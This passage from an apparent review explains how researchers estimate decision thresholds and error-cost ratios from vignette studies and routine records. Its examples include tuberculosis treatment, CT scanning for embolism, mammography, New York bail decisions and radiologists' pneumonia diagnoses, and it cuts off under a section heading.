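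The researchers then told clinicians the probability of influenza from a published risk score, updated with the result of a home test, and asked again. Clinicians changed 52% of their decisions, but the thresholds barely moved, to 26% and 59%. The threshold model predicts this, because new evidence should change the patient's probability of influenza but not the clinician's error costs.

Individual decisions fitted the model less well. Clinicians changed 62% of their decisions when the new probability fell on the other side of a group threshold, and 31% when it did not. These figures would have been 100% and 0% if every clinician had shared the group's thresholds and judged the first probability correctly. But only 23% of their initial estimates were within 25% of the risk score's figure, and 56% were too high.

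Some researchers already use thresholds from vignettes as targets for risk scores. *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models* (2026) tested whether pneumonia scores could identify patients with a risk below 10%, who would need no test, and patients with a risk above 40%, whom a doctor could treat at once.

### Treating tuberculosis without certainty

Cost ratios are easier to recover when the clinician's only options are to treat or not to treat. Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017), in *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*, estimated thresholds for this choice from 165 replies to six scenarios, which again used random probabilities. The table adds the cost ratio that each threshold implies.

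| Patient | Threshold for treating | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected meningitis, unstable | 0% | No finite value |
| Inpatient, unstable | 3.4% | 28 |
| Outpatient with suspected lung disease, unstable | 29.1% | 2.4 |
| Suspected meningitis, stable | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Outpatient with suspected lung disease, stable | 74.5% | 0.3 |
| Inpatient, stable | 79.6% | 0.3 |

The thresholds are lower for sicker patients and for more dangerous forms of the disease, as they should be if clinicians weigh the consequences. A doctor who does not treat a stable patient today can do so next week, so a false negative may only delay treatment. This may explain why the ratios for stable patients imply that needless treatment is three or four times as bad as a false negative.

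A more recent study reached a very different figure. In *Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique*, Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues (2025) gave 130 doctors, nurses and other health workers in South Africa and Lesotho twenty written cases of stable patients, ten set in a clinic and ten in a community screening programme. Experts separately estimated each patient's probability of tuberculosis with help from a statistical model. The threshold was 27.7% in the clinic and 37.7% in the community, for cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.7. When participants weighed the harms directly, the clinic threshold was 10 percentage points higher.

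Keter and colleagues also asked participants how likely they thought tuberculosis was. The experts' estimates for the clinic patients had ranged from 2% to 70%, but the participants' ranged from 47% to 80%. For one patient, the experts estimated 2%, the participants as a whole 47%, and the doctors among them 25%. When the researchers refitted the curve with the participants' own probabilities, the thresholds rose to 62.1% in the clinic and 60.5% in the community.

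This changes which error appears worse. Participants in the clinic treated a missed case as 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm when judged by the experts' probabilities, but only 0.6 times as bad when judged by their own. We would expect this difference if participants overestimated the odds of disease about fourfold near the threshold. If they believed their own estimates, the lower ratio better describes how they weighed the errors. However, Keter and colleagues suspect that some participants may have unconsciously raised their estimates to justify treating, and regard the higher thresholds as an upper bound.

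The refitted clinic threshold is also much closer to the 74.5% that Boyles and colleagues found for stable outpatients. If the clinicians in that study accepted the probabilities assigned to the cases, most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may come from how each study measured probability. Some of the disagreement could still be real, because Boyles and colleagues asked specifically about patients with HIV.

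### Changing the stakes

These studies vary the probability of disease and assume that clinicians have a threshold. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested that assumption by varying the benefits and harms of treatment. A lower benefit-to-harm ratio raises the threshold, so fewer physicians should treat if they follow one.

The 41 participants each considered six vignettes. Three concerned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and in all three the probability of an embolism was 50%. The other three concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer that only 16 participants had ever treated. In these, the decision depended on the risk of relapse, which was described without a number. Each set had a base case, a case with a higher benefit-to-harm ratio and a case with a lower one. The instructions gave the probability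 above which participants should treat in the base case.

Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio fell. The share went from 100% to 98% to 39% for embolism, and from 88% to 66% to 20% for leukaemia. This fits the general idea of a threshold, but it does not show how physicians set theirs. Djulbegovic and colleagues compared three possibilities.

The expected-utility threshold is the usual 1/(1 + B/H), with the benefit B and harm H taken from published research. The regret threshold has the same form, but B is how much the physician would regret failing to treat an ill patient and H is how much they would regret treating a healthy one. Participants rated both on sliding scales. Their median regret ratios for the three embolism cases were 5.3, 3.2 and 1.0, but individual ratios ranged from 0.05 to 100.

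The dual-process threshold comes from the psychological theory that people combine fast, intuitive thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give the formula as

T_dual = T_EU × [1 + γ / (2(1 − γ)) × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁)].

Here T_EU is the expected-utility threshold, B₁ and H₁ are the two regrets, and H₂ is the published harm of treatment. The weight γ ranges from 0 for pure deliberation to 1 for pure intuition, but the formula does not apply when γ is 1. The researchers estimate γ by dividing the gap between the expected-utility and regret thresholds by the expected-utility threshold.

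Suppose the published benefit-to-harm ratio is 4, so that T_EU is 20%, and a physician's regret ratio is 3, for a regret threshold of 25%. The two thresholds differ by a quarter of T_EU, so γ is 0.25. If H₁ and H₂ are equal, the dual-process threshold is 20% × [1 − 0.33], or 13.3%. This is lower than both other thresholds because the intuitive part of the model depends only on how the two regrets compare, not on the probability of disease. A physician who would regret a missed case more than needless treatment always has a threshold below T_EU.

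The next table gives the share of participants whose decisions matched each threshold.

| Vignette | Treated | Matched expected utility | Matched regret | Matched dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, high benefit-to-harm ratio | 100% | 100% | 90% | 73% |
| Embolism, base case | 98% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Embolism, low ratio | 39% | 39% | 76% | 73% |
| Leukaemia, high ratio | 88% | 88% | 56% | 80% |
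| Leukaemia, base case | 66% | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| Leukaemia, low ratio | 20% | 20% | 61% | 98% |

The first two columns of percentages are identical because expected utility favored treatment in all six vignettes. Even in the embolism case with the lowest ratio, the calculated threshold was no higher than the 50% probability of disease, yet 61% of participants declined to treat. An analyst would infer that these participants considered a missed embolism less bad than needless treatment, although the vignette's figures implied it was at least as bad. They may have distrusted those figures, or felt that harm they caused by treating was worse than harm from the disease.

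Across all six vignettes, the dual-process threshold matched 85% of decisions, the regret threshold 76% and the expected utility threshold 68%. The odds of a match with the dual-process threshold were 2.61 times the odds with expected utility and 1.75 times the odds with regret. The published text swaps these two ratios, but the correct order is clear from the confidence intervals beside them. The advantage of regret over expected utility was borderline (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.056).

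This support for the dual-process model is weaker than it may seem, because most of the model's lead comes from the leukaemia case with the low ratio. Without that case, the three models match 82%, 79% and 78% of decisions. The comparison also favours the regret and dual-process models, because both use each participant's own ratings of the case, while expected utility gives everyone the same threshold. Participants who had already decided against treatment could have adjusted their regret ratings to fit. Djulbegovic and colleagues call for larger studies and say that some physicians may well follow one of the other two models.

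### Imaginary patients and small samples

Clinicians answering a vignette don't have to face a patient they failed to treat. They also can't examine the patient or arrange to see them the next day, and they can choose only from the options given. Cai and colleagues point out that their three options did not include a delayed prescription, which the patient fills only if symptoms persist. A doctor who would have written one had to pick something else, and that choice counted in the curve as evidence about the threshold.

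The samples were also small and mostly volunteers. Djulbegovic and colleagues recruited by email from one university and a discussion group on evidence-based medicine, and 71% of their participants already knew the formal principles of decision analysis. In the influenza study, each clinician assessed only about three cases. With 200 clinicians, that is enough to estimate a threshold for the group, but it usually leaves a wide range of possible thresholds for any one clinician.

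*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that physicians estimate individual patients' risks poorly and that the thresholds they give intuitively differ from those implied by their treatment decisions. It argues that thresholds, though a doubtful guide to what physicians should do, may still be useful for comparing physicians with each other or with a proposed standard. Such comparisons can be more reliable than the thresholds themselves, because a badly worded case or a lack of real consequences may shift everyone's answers in the same direction. But the comparisons work only if the groups read the cases in the same way. For example, a Swiss and an American doctor who both choose to "order tests" may have different tests, waiting times and costs in mind.

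## Can the cost ratio be estimated from routine records?

Hospital and court records avoid the main weakness of vignettes because they contain millions of decisions that experts made about real people, with real consequences. But nobody chose the cases or recorded how likely each patient was to be ill, so the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the same records that contain the decisions.

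### Missing outcomes and missing evidence

Records often contain outcomes only for cases that received one of the two decisions, a problem researchers call selective labels. A scan shows whether a patient has a clot in the lungs, but if the doctor does not order one, the file usually contains no diagnosis, even if the patient had a clot. Bail records can show whether a released defendant returned for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned if released.

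Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 10% sees four groups of patients, with risks of 2%, 8%, 12% and 30%, and scans the last two. An analyst who knew every outcome would place the threshold between 8% and 12%. The midpoint of 10% gives a cost ratio of 9. But the files show no clots among the unscanned patients. If the analyst counted all of those patients as healthy, the threshold would seem to lie between 0% and 12%, and the midpoint of 6% would give a cost ratio of 15.7.

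Records also omit much of what the expert saw. Suppose 200 patients have identical files. Half look well and have a 2% risk, while the other half are struggling to breathe and have a 20% risk. The same doctor scans only the breathless patients and finds 20 clots. A statistical model trained on the scanned patients would estimate a 20% risk for all 200. The doctor would then appear to have scanned half of a group at 20% risk and sent the rest home, which suggests a threshold of about 20% and a cost ratio of 4 instead of 9.

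Laidlaw and Russell studied the reverse situation, in which the expert ignores some of the evidence that the analyst has. Recording the missing outcomes would not solve the problem here, because the model would then give all 200 patients a risk of 11%, and the doctor would seem to be choosing among them at random.

### Why the average misleads

An expert's threshold is the risk of the least suspicious case that the expert still acted on. The share of positive results among all the cases acted on can be far above this threshold, because it also counts the obvious cases. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* covers 40,829 Dutch screens read by 21 radiologists. The programme recalled 2.33% of the women for further tests and found cancer in 0.64%, so about 27% of the recalled women had cancer. A threshold of 27% would imply a cost ratio of less than 3, but that figure is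 an average over women with obvious tumours and women with faint shadows.

The average also depends on which patients a doctor sees. Suppose two doctors both scan everyone with a risk of 5% or more, which implies a cost ratio of 19 for each. Half of the first doctor's scanned patients have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, so 10% of the scans are positive. The second doctor works in a hospital with sicker patients, where half of those scanned have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, so 20% of the scans are positive. Estimating the cost ratios from these averages would give 9 for the first doctor and 4 for the second.

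Economists get around this by looking at marginal cases, the ones the expert only just decided to act on. If a doctor scans every patient whose risk of a clot is above 5%, about 5% of those just above that threshold will turn out to have one. The analyst doesn't need to know what happened to the unscanned patients, because the marginal patients were all scanned. But these patients are hard to identify from a file that omits part of what the doctor saw.

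### Scanning for clots in the lungs

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Doctors ordered a chest CT scan, which can detect a pulmonary embolism, in 3.8% of the visits. The researchers counted a scan as positive if the hospital then admitted the patient with a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, and 6.9% of scans were positive.

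The tenth of doctors who scanned least ordered scans for 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most ordered them for 8.2%. The data fit a difference in the doctors' thresholds rather than in how sick their patients were. For each additional percentage point of patients scanned, the share of positive scans fell by about a third of a percentage point. Lower thresholds would produce this fall if patients were similar, because the extra scans would go to people at low risk. If the heavy users had sicker patients and everyone used the same threshold, the heavy users' scans should have been positive more often.

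Abaluck and colleagues estimated the thresholds with a model in which each patient has a probability q of a positive scan. q depends on recorded characteristics such as age and past illnesses, on how ill the doctor's patients are in general, and on anything the doctor noticed that is missing from the insurance claims. Each doctor has a threshold τ and orders a scan when q > τ.

The researchers first estimated each patient's probability of getting a scan, given the patient's recorded characteristics and doctor. They then treated the scanned patients in the lowest tenth of these probabilities as marginal. Their files contained so little to justify a scan that something unrecorded must have tipped the decision.

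The outcomes of scanned patients with low recorded risk can help estimate the doctor's threshold. Suppose unrecorded signs can add 0 to 4 percentage points to a patient's risk, and the doctor orders a scan when the total is at least 5%. A patient with a recorded risk of 1% reaches this threshold only if the signs add the full 4 points, so every scanned patient in this group has a risk of exactly 5%. Patients with a recorded risk of 3% are scanned if the signs add at least 2 points. If all additions are equally likely, those scanned have risks between 5% and 7%, averaging 6%. The share of positive scans therefore approaches the threshold as recorded risk falls toward 1%.

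Many doctors scanned no marginal patients. To estimate these doctors' thresholds, the researchers used the other doctors' data to learn how quickly positive results become more common as patients get further from the margin. They also had to remove statistical noise, because a doctor could enter the sample with as few as seven scans, and one more positive result would then noticeably change the estimate.

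After this correction, the mean threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. A doctor at the mean acts as if failing to scan a patient who would have tested positive were 17 times as bad as a needless scan. For a doctor one standard deviation higher, at 11%, the ratio is 8. Less experienced doctors and those in regions with high medical spending had lower thresholds, but the researchers found no link between thresholds and the ranking of the doctor's medical school or limits on malpractice claims. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

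These ratios are for positive scans. The ratio that the same decisions imply for missed embolisms depends on how accurate scans are assumed to be. Abaluck and colleagues take from earlier research that a scan detects 83% of embolisms and is wrongly positive in 4% of patients without one. At those rates, a patient with a 5.6% chance of a positive scan has a 2% chance of an embolism, and the cost ratio for a missed embolism is 48. If scans still detected 83% of embolisms but never gave a false positive, the chance of an embolism would be 6.7% and the ratio would be 14.

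### Scanning the wrong patients

The researchers also calculated what the threshold should be. They assumed that treating an embolism lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, valued a life at $1 million because the patients were elderly, and used a price of $300 for a scan. The best threshold was a 6.2% chance of a positive result, and 84% of doctors had thresholds below that. The mean threshold was 5.6%, but a few doctors with very high thresholds pull the mean up. Under the distribution the researchers assume, half of the doctors have thresholds below about 4.5%.

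The conclusion that doctors overuse the scanner is sensitive to these inputs. If the scanner's false-positive rate is 3%, the best threshold is 5.0%, and 67% of doctors have thresholds below it. If the rate is zero, which the researchers consider unlikely, the best threshold is 1.5%, and only 10% of doctors are below it. Valuing a life at $500,000 would raise the best threshold to 14.3%.

Choosing the wrong patients did more harm than scanning too many. Patients who had been in hospital in the previous 30 days were slightly less likely to get a scan than otherwise similar patients, although their scans were positive about three times as often as others' (19.8% against 6.6%). Doctors scanned patients with chronic lung disease, whose symptoms resemble those of an embolism, more often but found fewer clots. The risk that doctors appeared to assign to a patient was off by 2.3 percentage points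 on average, which is large compared with a threshold of 5.6%.

Abaluck and colleagues simulated what would happen if doctors kept their thresholds but weighted the recorded risk factors correctly. The number of scans rose by 14%, and the number of positive scans rose from 5,019 to 7,526. They valued the loss from the wrong weights at $35.9 million in their sample, compared with $8.1 million from thresholds that were too low. An analyst who recovered only the thresholds would therefore miss most of the estimated loss.

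### Doctors who rank patients alike

The estimates depend on the assumption that all doctors rank patients in the same way. In the model, each recorded risk factor gets the same weight from every doctor, even when that weight is mistaken, and every doctor gets equally useful information from examining the patient. Doctors can differ only in how ill their patients are and how far down the ranking they order scans.

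Suppose two doctors each scan 100 of 1,000 similar patients. One finds ten clots and the other finds five, because the first is better at examining people. The model doesn't account for differences in skill, so its estimates would wrongly give the first doctor sicker patients and a higher threshold. Abaluck and colleagues tried a version of the model in which the amount of unrecorded information varies between doctors and found a similar spread of thresholds. In a later study of radiologists, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu allowed accuracy itself to differ.

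Like the parole data, these records can't separate a doctor's threshold from mistaken beliefs about risk. Doctors scanned 3.1% of Black patients and 3.9% of others, yet the scans of Black patients were positive more often (8.5% against 6.8%). The researchers generally interpret such patterns as misjudged risk rather than a different threshold, because they see no obvious reason to value finding an embolism less in most of the neglected groups. Doctors also scanned too few of the younger patients, who had more years of life to gain. Alzheimer's disease may be an exception, because doctors might reasonably see less benefit in treating an embolism in someone with a severe, progressive illness.

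### Reading the ratio from a mammography curve

Screening mammography offers another way to estimate the cost ratio, because radiologists can rate how suspicious an image looks as well as decide whether to recall the woman. The ratings trace out an ROC curve. If the radiologists' operating point on the curve is optimal, the slope at that point and the prevalence of cancer together determine the cost ratio.

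Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, estimated the cost ratio using data from a large US trial of digital mammography. They call it the relative utility and define it as the benefit of detecting a cancer divided by the benefit of correctly leaving a healthy woman alone. Their preferred estimate is 162 ± 14%, or roughly 139 to 185.

In the trial, 0.59% of women had cancer, so there were 168 healthy women for each one with the disease. A cost ratio of 162 corresponds to a slope of 168/162, or just over 1. The implied threshold is 0.6%, about the same as the average risk, so the radiologists acted as if they should recall any woman whose mammogram raised her probability of cancer.

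The estimate is more uncertain than the 14% implies. Abbey and colleagues obtained values from 66 to 227, corresponding to thresholds from 1.5% to 0.4%, depending on the rating scale, the statistical model of the curve and the part of the curve they fitted. Slopes are generally difficult to estimate because two curves can pass through the same operating point and fit the ratings about equally well, but have very different slopes there.

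The estimate also changed with how long the researchers waited before counting a woman as free of cancer. Screening studies wait in order to deal with selective labels. Radiologists don't order a biopsy for a woman whose mammogram looks normal, but a cancer they missed will often be diagnosed within a year or so. A longer wait catches more of the missed cancers but also counts some that developed after the screen.

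Even a perfectly measured curve might leave a wide range of possible cost ratios. In the Dutch screening study, moving the operating point would have either substantially reduced the number of cancers found or gained relatively little. This suggests that the curve bends sharply near where the radiologists operate. At a sharp bend, the same point is best for many different cost ratios, so a radiologist with a ratio of 60 and another with a ratio of 200 could reasonably recall almost the same women.

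A follow-up paper, *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* (Abbey, Gallas and colleagues, 2014), used a slope of 1.03 to score different breast imaging methods. It warns against applying this value to other medical tasks or other countries, where the prevalence of disease and the weighting of the two errors may differ.

### Asking whether any cost ratio fits

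The slope method assumes that radiologists work at the best point on their curve, so it produces a cost ratio even for someone whose decisions no ratio could justify. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead asks whether any cost ratio, combined with any unrecorded information, could make a person's decisions the best available.

The main application is to bail decisions in New York City. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Detaining someone who would have appeared is a false positive, and releasing someone who fails to appear is a false negative.

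If the judge assesses risk correctly and minimises expected cost, every released defendant had a risk at or below the judge's threshold, given everything the judge knew. The average of such risks can't exceed the threshold, so the share who fail to appear in any group of released defendants must also be at or below it. By the same argument, the share who would have failed to appear in any group of detained defendants must be at or above it. This holds whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, so the test doesn't require the analyst to model the unrecorded information.

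Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have failed to appear, but if courts assign cases more or less at random, other judges' decisions can put bounds on how many would have. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants of a certain type, and 18 of them fail to appear. The outcomes for the 10 detained defendants are unknown, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would fail to appear if all were released. A strict judge who sees 100 similar defendants releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. Subtracting those 6 leaves between 12 and 22 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detained, or 30% to 55%, who would have failed to appear if released.

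The strict judge's threshold can therefore be no higher than 55%. If this judge also releases some defendants with longer criminal records, and 35% of them fail to appear, the threshold must be at least 35% and the cost ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.9. But if 60% of those released defendants had failed to appear, no threshold would fit. The judge could have detained some of them, released an equal number from the safer group, and had fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail. That exchange would be better at any cost ratio. Rambachan calls this pattern a misranking.

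The test requires two kinds of outside knowledge. First, the analyst needs a limit on how the missing cases could have turned out. Without that limit, the detained defendants might all have been certain to miss their court dates, and the judge might have known this. Second, the analyst has to rule out some reasons for the costs to differ between defendants. If a judge may have a separate cost ratio for every combination of age, charge and criminal record, almost any set of decisions can be justified by some choice of ratios.

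### What the New York bail records show

Rambachan used 569,256 cases from 2008 to 2013 and tested the 25 judges who had heard the most, at least 5,000 each. For each judge, a machine learning model sorted the cases into ten levels of predicted risk. The model was trained on defendants whom other judges had released. Rambachan then compared released defendants in the riskier half with detained defendants in the safer half.

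Depending on the version of the test, a judge's costs had to be the same for all defendants or could vary with race, age or the seriousness of the charge. The table shows how many of the 25 judges made decisions that no permitted cost ratio could justify. The last column corrects for running 25 separate tests, in which one or two judges would be likely to fail by chance.

| What the judge's costs may depend on | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
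|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The corrected figures are lower bounds because the test can miss a judge's mistakes when the data are too sparse or the limits on the missing outcomes are too loose. A judge may also fail the test without misjudging risk, if the costs depend on something the test did not allow for, such as whether the defendant has young children at home.

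Some other objections seem less serious. Judges in New York often set bail rather than simply releasing or detaining someone, so treating the decision as yes-or-no is a simplification. In an extended analysis that included the bail amount, at least 32% of the judges failed. Counting new arrests as well as missed court dates gave results similar to the main ones.

For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest misranking involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest tenths. Where the data were informative, these judges acted as if the gap in risk between the safest and riskiest defendants were smaller than it was. This is a problem for copying a judge's cost ratio into an algorithm, because a judge who underestimates high risks and overestimates low ones will look lenient in some cases and strict in others.

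Rambachan also simulated having an algorithm replace the judges who failed. The comparison assumed the worst outcome consistent with the limits on the missing data. An algorithm that took over only the safest and riskiest cases did at least as well as the judges at every cost ratio considered, and up to 20% better at some. An algorithm that took over all of their cases did no better than the judges, or did worse, when a missed court date was between about 1.3 and 3.3 times as bad as a needless detention. In the medium-risk cases, the judges probably had useful information about the defendants that the algorithm lacked.

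### A point, a range or nothing

The estimate of 17 for the emergency doctors is valid only if they rank patients alike, and the estimate of 162 for the radiologists is valid only if they already work at the best point on their curve. An analyst unwilling to make such strong assumptions can still estimate a range for the cost ratio if similar cases reach several decision-makers at random. The width of the range depends largely on the most lenient decision-maker. If the lenient judge in the earlier example had released 99 of the 100 defendants and 22 had failed to appear, the strict judge's threshold would be at most 42.5%, and the cost ratio would lie between 1.4 and 1.9 instead of between 0.8 and 1.9.

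Even if the analyst knew every outcome, the range would not usually narrow to a single value. The average risk of released defendants is below the judge's threshold, and the average risk of detained defendants is above it. Without a model of what the judge saw, the analyst cannot tell from the file where the threshold lies between those two averages.

Records can also fail to identify a ratio, either because nearly every ratio fits them or because none does. Nearly every ratio fits when the analyst has no information about the missing outcomes or allows the costs to vary with everything in the file. No ratio fits when a judge misranks defendants, and collecting more cases would only confirm this. Many hospitals are closer to the first situation. If a hospital never follows up the patients it sends home, the rate of disease among those it treats can still put an upper limit on its threshold,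 and so a lower limit on its cost ratio. For example, if 10% of a group of treated patients were ill and the doctors judged the risks correctly, the ratio would be at least 9, but the records would fit a ratio of 90 equally well.

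## Do practitioners differ in their values or in their accuracy?

The CT scan study attributed differences between doctors mainly to their thresholds, because it assumed that all doctors rank patients the same way. Without that assumption, a doctor who scans many patients may be unusually worried about missing a clot, or may be bad at telling which patients have one. Anyone reusing experts' cost ratios has to know which explanation is correct, because a ratio that reflects poor accuracy doesn't measure the expert's values.

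### When both error rates are known

Differences in values are easiest to separate from differences in accuracy when the analyst knows the truth about every case. In trauma triage, a physician decides whether to transfer an injured patient to a trauma centre. Keeping a severely injured patient is a false negative (under-triage), and transferring a patient with minor injuries is a false positive (over-triage). *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, which tested simulated cases on physicians in western Pennsylvania, points out that each error rate depends on both how well a physician distinguishes severe injuries from minor ones and how inclined the physician is to transfer a patient when unsure. It separates the two with signal detection theory, which Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) had already used in *Sources of non-compliance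 with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* to study why physicians depart from triage guidelines.

In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the evidence for severely injured patients and for the others follows two bell curves of equal width. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Then

accuracy = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate),

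slope of the ROC curve = exp{[z(false positive rate)² − z(true positive rate)²] / 2}.

Accuracy here is the distance between the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The formula from Metz and colleagues gives the cost ratio from the slope and the share of patients with severe injuries.

Suppose two physicians each fail to transfer 30% of severely injured patients. Dr Adams needlessly transfers 10% of the other patients and Dr Brown 30%, so Adams has an accuracy (d′) of 1.8 and Brown 1.0. If 10% of patients are severely injured, Adams's decisions imply that missing a severe injury is 4.5 times as bad as a needless transfer, and Brown's imply that it is 9 times as bad. Adams is much more accurate but misses as many patients as Brown because Adams waits for stronger evidence. If Adams weighed the two errors as Brown does, Adams would miss only 18%. Telling Brown to worry more about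 missed injuries would mostly produce more needless transfers, so Brown would benefit more from training in how to recognise severe injuries.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Hospital records usually show only one of the two error rates. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) uses such records from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. When a physician suspects pneumonia, a radiologist reads the patient's chest X-ray, and the physician uses the report to decide whether to diagnose pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the pneumonia was real, so the records do not show false positives. They do show many false negatives, because untreated patients with pneumonia tend to come back. The researchers counted a false negative when a patient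 left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days.

Chan and colleagues analysed 4,663,840 X-rays from 1999 to 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. A radiologist's diagnosis rate is the share of his or her patients diagnosed with pneumonia. Chan and colleagues define the miss rate as the share of all the radiologist's patients, ill or healthy, who went home with undiagnosed pneumonia.

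Comparing radiologists is fair only if they see similar patients. The departments generally gave each X-ray to whichever radiologist was available, so among patients who arrived at the same place and time, the choice of radiologist was close to random. The researchers checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, which strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia but only weakly predicted how often the assigned radiologist diagnosed it. The F-statistic, a measure of how much the characteristics jointly predict, was 608 for the patient's diagnosis and 2.3 for the radiologist's diagnosis rate.

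If all radiologists were equally accurate and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis would either catch a case, removing one miss, or treat someone healthy, leaving the number of misses unchanged. For every 100 extra diagnoses, misses should therefore fall by between 0 and 100. In the data they rose by 29 (standard error 3). A naive reading would be that treating people for pneumonia makes them more likely to come back with it.

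Sicker patients could also explain why radiologists who diagnose more cases miss more, and these radiologists did see slightly sicker patients. Patients' recorded characteristics alone predicted about 10 more misses per 100 extra diagnoses. But in the 44 of 104 locations where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the characteristics predicted only 2 more misses, and the actual increase was 34. Another estimation method gave increases of only 6 to 8, so the size of the relationship is less certain than its direction.

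The same reasoning makes it possible to rank some pairs of radiologists by accuracy without a detailed model. *The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains that a radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague and also misses more must be less accurate. A radiologist who diagnoses fewer patients must also be less accurate if the number of extra misses is greater than the number of diagnoses withheld. If one radiologist diagnoses 100 patients in 1,000 and misses 10, and a colleague diagnoses 90 and misses 25, the colleague is less accurate, because making 10 fewer diagnoses could have caused at most 10 of the 15 extra misses. If the colleague had missed 15 patients, a stricter threshold could explain the whole difference.

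### From two rates to a cost ratio

Ranking radiologists by accuracy does not show how they weigh the two errors. To estimate those weights, Chan and colleagues assumed that each patient has a hidden severity, which follows a standard bell curve. In their model, a patient has pneumonia if severity exceeds 1.635, as it does for 5.1% of patients. The radiologist sees only a signal, which also follows a standard bell curve and has a correlation of α with severity. If α is 1, the radiologist sees severity exactly, and if α is 0, the radiologist learns nothing from the X-ray.

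After seeing a signal w, the radiologist's best guess of the severity is α × w, with a standard deviation of √(1 − α²). The probability of pneumonia is the share of that narrower bell curve above 1.635. A radiologist who minimises expected cost diagnoses pneumonia when this probability is above 1/(1 + cost ratio), which happens when the signal is above

cut-off = [1.635 − √(1 − α²) × z(cost ratio / (1 + cost ratio))] / α.

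The decision threshold is a probability that depends only on the cost ratio, while the cut-off is a point on the radiologist's own scale of evidence and also depends on the radiologist's accuracy.

At the study's average cost ratio of 6.71, the decision threshold is 13% and the z term is 1.13. With an accuracy of 0.76, the cut-off is (1.635 − 0.65 × 1.13)/0.76, or 1.19, and 11.8% of signals exceed it. With an accuracy of 0.93, the cut-off is 1.31 and the diagnosis rate is 9.5%. The table gives the model's results for 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia.

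| | Accuracy 0.76 | Accuracy 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Decision threshold | 13% | 13% |
| Patients diagnosed | 118 | 95 |
| Correct diagnoses | 36 | 46 |
| False positives | 82 | 49 |
| False negatives | 15 | 5 |

These two radiologists have the same values, but the less accurate one diagnoses a quarter more patients and misses three times as many cases. That radiologist is unsure about more patients and, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, diagnoses many of them to be safe.

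An analyst who wrongly assumed both radiologists had an accuracy of 0.85, about the average in the study, would infer cost ratios of 7.5 and 5.2 from their diagnosis rates and report a disagreement about values that does not exist.

With a cost ratio of 6.71, the diagnosis rate peaks at an accuracy of about 0.72 and falls on either side, so less accurate radiologists do not always diagnose more patients. A radiologist with an accuracy of 0.5 would diagnose 9.4% of patients, almost the same share as the one with an accuracy of 0.93. A radiologist who learned nothing from the X-ray would give every patient the average risk of 5.1%, which is below the 13% threshold, and would diagnose nobody.

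The miss rate resolves this ambiguity because, within the model, each combination of diagnosis rate and miss rate corresponds to one accuracy and one cost ratio. A radiologist who diagnoses 11.8% of patients and misses 1.5% has an accuracy of 0.76 and a cost ratio of 6.71. A radiologist with the same diagnosis rate who misses 0.7% has an accuracy of 0.88 and a cost ratio of 8.4.

### How much depends on the bell curves

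The records provide only one operating point for each radiologist, and the slope at that point comes from the bell curves. As with the mammography estimates, a different curve through the same point could give a different cost ratio. The abstract of the 2022 published version therefore describes accuracy and preferences as "partially identified".

Even locating the point takes some assumptions. The records do not show how many patients had pneumonia, because nobody knows how many of the treated patients did. Without the bell curves, Chan and colleagues could say only that the share of patients with pneumonia was between 1.5% and 7.4%. They also had to allow for X-rays that physicians ordered for other reasons, such as a suspected broken rib, which they estimated at 33.6% of the total. Some patients who returned with pneumonia had developed it after the X-ray. Chan and colleagues estimate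 from the model that this happened to 2.6% of the at-risk patients who were healthy and undiagnosed at the first visit.

Half of the radiologists also read 507 X-rays or fewer. Under the model, 507 X-rays would include about 340 patients at risk and 17 with pneumonia, too few to estimate a radiologist's accuracy and cost ratio well. The researchers therefore assumed that both quantities, after a change of scale, follow bell-shaped distributions across radiologists, and pulled each radiologist's estimates towards the average.

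### Mostly the same values

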